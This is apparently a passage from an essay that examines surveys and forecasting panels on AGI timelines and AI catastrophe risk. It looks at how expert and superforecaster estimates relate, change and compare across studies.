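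A researcher can also give a high risk estimate and still be optimistic overall. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy preference can't stand in for a risk estimate, because one person might want to slow down over a 0.5% risk while another might accept a 6% risk for the benefits.

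### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). According to TechSpot, 76% of the 475 people surveyed for the report thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About two thirds of respondents worked in universities, and just over half were in North America.

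The result shows that most researchers of this kind shared the view of the capability skeptics in this history, at least in early 2025. But it doesn't show when they expected AGI. Someone who thinks current methods will fail may expect a better method in ten years, so the 76% is compatible with AI Impacts' date of 2042. The result is even less informative about risk, because the question did not cover what AGI would do.

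The report is also partly out of date. A panel of 24 researchers worked on it from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. They wrote that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked humanlike memory of past events. Models have since become far better at planning, though not at continuous learning.

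### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute asks them new questions every month, and also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

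The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports AGI forecasts collected in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI strictly, as an AI system on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert thought it equally likely to come before or after 2050. For superforecasters the year was 2047.

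The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two median answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). On the same condition, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, or about 20% and 60% overall. These products are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

The institute also asked when the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is a different question from when it will exist. A panelist might expect a system to meet the definition in 2040 but think colleagues would take another ten years to accept it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, raised this objection to an earlier question about the speed of AI progress. The institute had first presented the answers to that earlier question as the experts' own probabilities,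 but they were predictions of how the panel would judge the matter. It corrected its wording but said the error did not affect the main findings.

Progress in three areas was faster than the panel's forecasts suggested:

- **Programming tasks.** In the April and May survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success on METR's time horizon measure. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was still slightly below the forecast, but more than seven months of the year remained.
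- **Competitive programming.** In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports.
- **Mathematics.** In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay institute's prize problems, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge developed with Claude came in November 2026.

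The second example is weaker than it looks. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The third example doesn't contradict the forecast, since 2026 is before 2040. But people who expected a proof by 2026 would have put the probability of one by 2040 much higher than 60%.

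Such rapid progress gives the experts a reason to expect AGI sooner, though how much sooner depends on what they think AGI requires beyond good benchmark scores. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked what faster progress would mean for risk. It defined an AI catastrophe as an event in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in its rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

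The table shows the median expert's estimates. The estimates for the two scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The middle column, where experts did not have to assume either scenario, comes from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress to 2030 |
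|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Superforecasters gave lower figures when they were not asked to assume a scenario: 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. Their estimates also roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress.

The risk by 2030 is more than 12 times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and the risk by 2100 is five times as high. As with Person A, the proportional increase is largest for the nearest date. But A's risk by 2100 hardly changed, and an earlier date alone does not easily explain a fivefold increase. If AGI is certain in the rapid scenario, the risk given AGI is 10%. For the same risk given AGI to produce the 2% in the slow scenario, experts would have to think AGI had only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100. That seems too low, because the slow scenario covers only the years to 2030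 and leaves another 70 for AGI to arrive, and especially because the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance overall.

The experts therefore probably think that rapid progress also makes advanced AI more dangerous. Their written reasons support this, as both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt. The calculation is only a rough check, because it combines medians from two surveys and because AI could cause such a catastrophe without being AGI.

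The experts disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some thought smaller disasters would first lead governments to impose protective rules. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Most of these experts evidently expected AI to cause serious harm but not a global catastrophe.

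### Did the same people change their minds?

The 2026 panel compared its risk estimates under imagined conditions. This shows how experts think risk depends on the speed of progress, but not whether anyone raised an estimate after seeing rapid progress. AI Impacts' surveys cover real changes over time, but the 2023 and 2024 respondents were not all the same people.

Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers in one survey put the risk at 5% and 40 put it at 10%. In the next survey, 45 say 5% and 55 say 10%. The median has doubled, but this could happen without anyone changing their mind, if 15 people who say 10% replied in place of 15 who say 5%. A change in who works in the field could have the same effect, since many people joined AI research after ChatGPT and may have chosen it for different reasons than earlier researchers did.

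A median can also hide changes in individual estimates. If 30 people in a group of 100 raise their estimate from 5% to 10% and another 30 lower theirs from 10% to 5%, the median stays the same.

Even a repeated survey of the same people wouldn't settle the question if it published only the medians. Half the group might bring their AGI date forward without changing their risk estimate, while the other half raised their risk estimate without changing their AGI date. Both medians could then move together without anyone raising their risk estimate because of a shorter AGI forecast. To find out whether anyone did, researchers would need both answers from each person at two different times.

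The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect data of this kind. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity a technology of the century (level 8) and agriculture a technology of the millennium (level 9). The institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

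The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts moved much further, in both directions. Among all the matched participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level.

This is evidence that individuals changed their minds about AI's importance, but it doesn't show whether they changed their minds about its danger. A person could move from level 8 to level 9 because they expected AI to cure more diseases. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to run the panel for three years (*Introducing LEAP*). If it asks the same experts about AGI and catastrophe again, it could test directly whether those who shorten their AGI forecasts also raise their risk estimates.

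### When skeptical and worried forecasters debated each other

The Forecasting Research Institute had already studied what would change people's estimates of AI risk. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were concerned about an existential catastrophe from AI and 11 who were skeptical of one. The skeptics did not necessarily doubt what AI would be able to do. The concerned participants were all experts on the subject, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters.

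The participants read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute published the study in 2024 and summarises it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented it in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

| Group | Median risk by 2100, before | Median risk by 2100, after |
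|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

After eight weeks of discussion, the groups still differed by about 20 percentage points. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or 5%.

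The two-factor formula suggests why. If the concerned group was certain that AGI would arrive by 2100, its second factor was 20%. If the skeptics had the same second factor, their 0.12% estimate would imply a 0.6% chance of AGI this century. That is hard to believe, because most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk gave about a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI existed.

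If the skeptics held a similar view, their second factor was about 0.16%. Even certainty that AGI would arrive this century would then raise their risk estimate only from 0.12% to 0.16%. Such a person could conclude from news about o3 or coding agents that AGI was close without becoming noticeably more worried. To become more worried, they would need evidence that AGI was likely to escape control or that people would be unable to stop it.

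But the groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, the skeptics seem to have expected some serious harms to arrive slowly. If faster progress persuaded them that one percentage point of that 30% would be an existential catastrophe this century, their estimate for 2100 would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%, roughly a ninefold increase. A shorter AGI forecast might therefore raise their risk estimate more than the simple calculation suggests, if it also led them to expect harm to follow more quickly.

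### Are accurate forecasters more worried?

If people who predicted recent AI progress well also gave high risk estimates, that would be a reason to take those estimates more seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked this with the first results from the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters took part. At that point, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

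Both the AI experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, models scored much higher than most participants had expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across these four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

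But the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term existential risk.

The accuracy scores were based on 38 questions, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI. Participants had expected green technology to develop faster than it did. Someone who expects every technology to advance slowly would have done badly on the AI questions and well on those about carbon capture. The overall score could therefore hide a connection between being right about AI and being worried about it.

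Predicting a benchmark score also does not test a person's estimate of the second factor, because a forecaster could foresee the mathematics medal exactly and still have no idea whether people could control an AGI. Individual participants were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Such a rule can be used to predict when a model will reach a certain score, but not to predict risk, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to extend a trend.

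The tournament's next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. AI experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.
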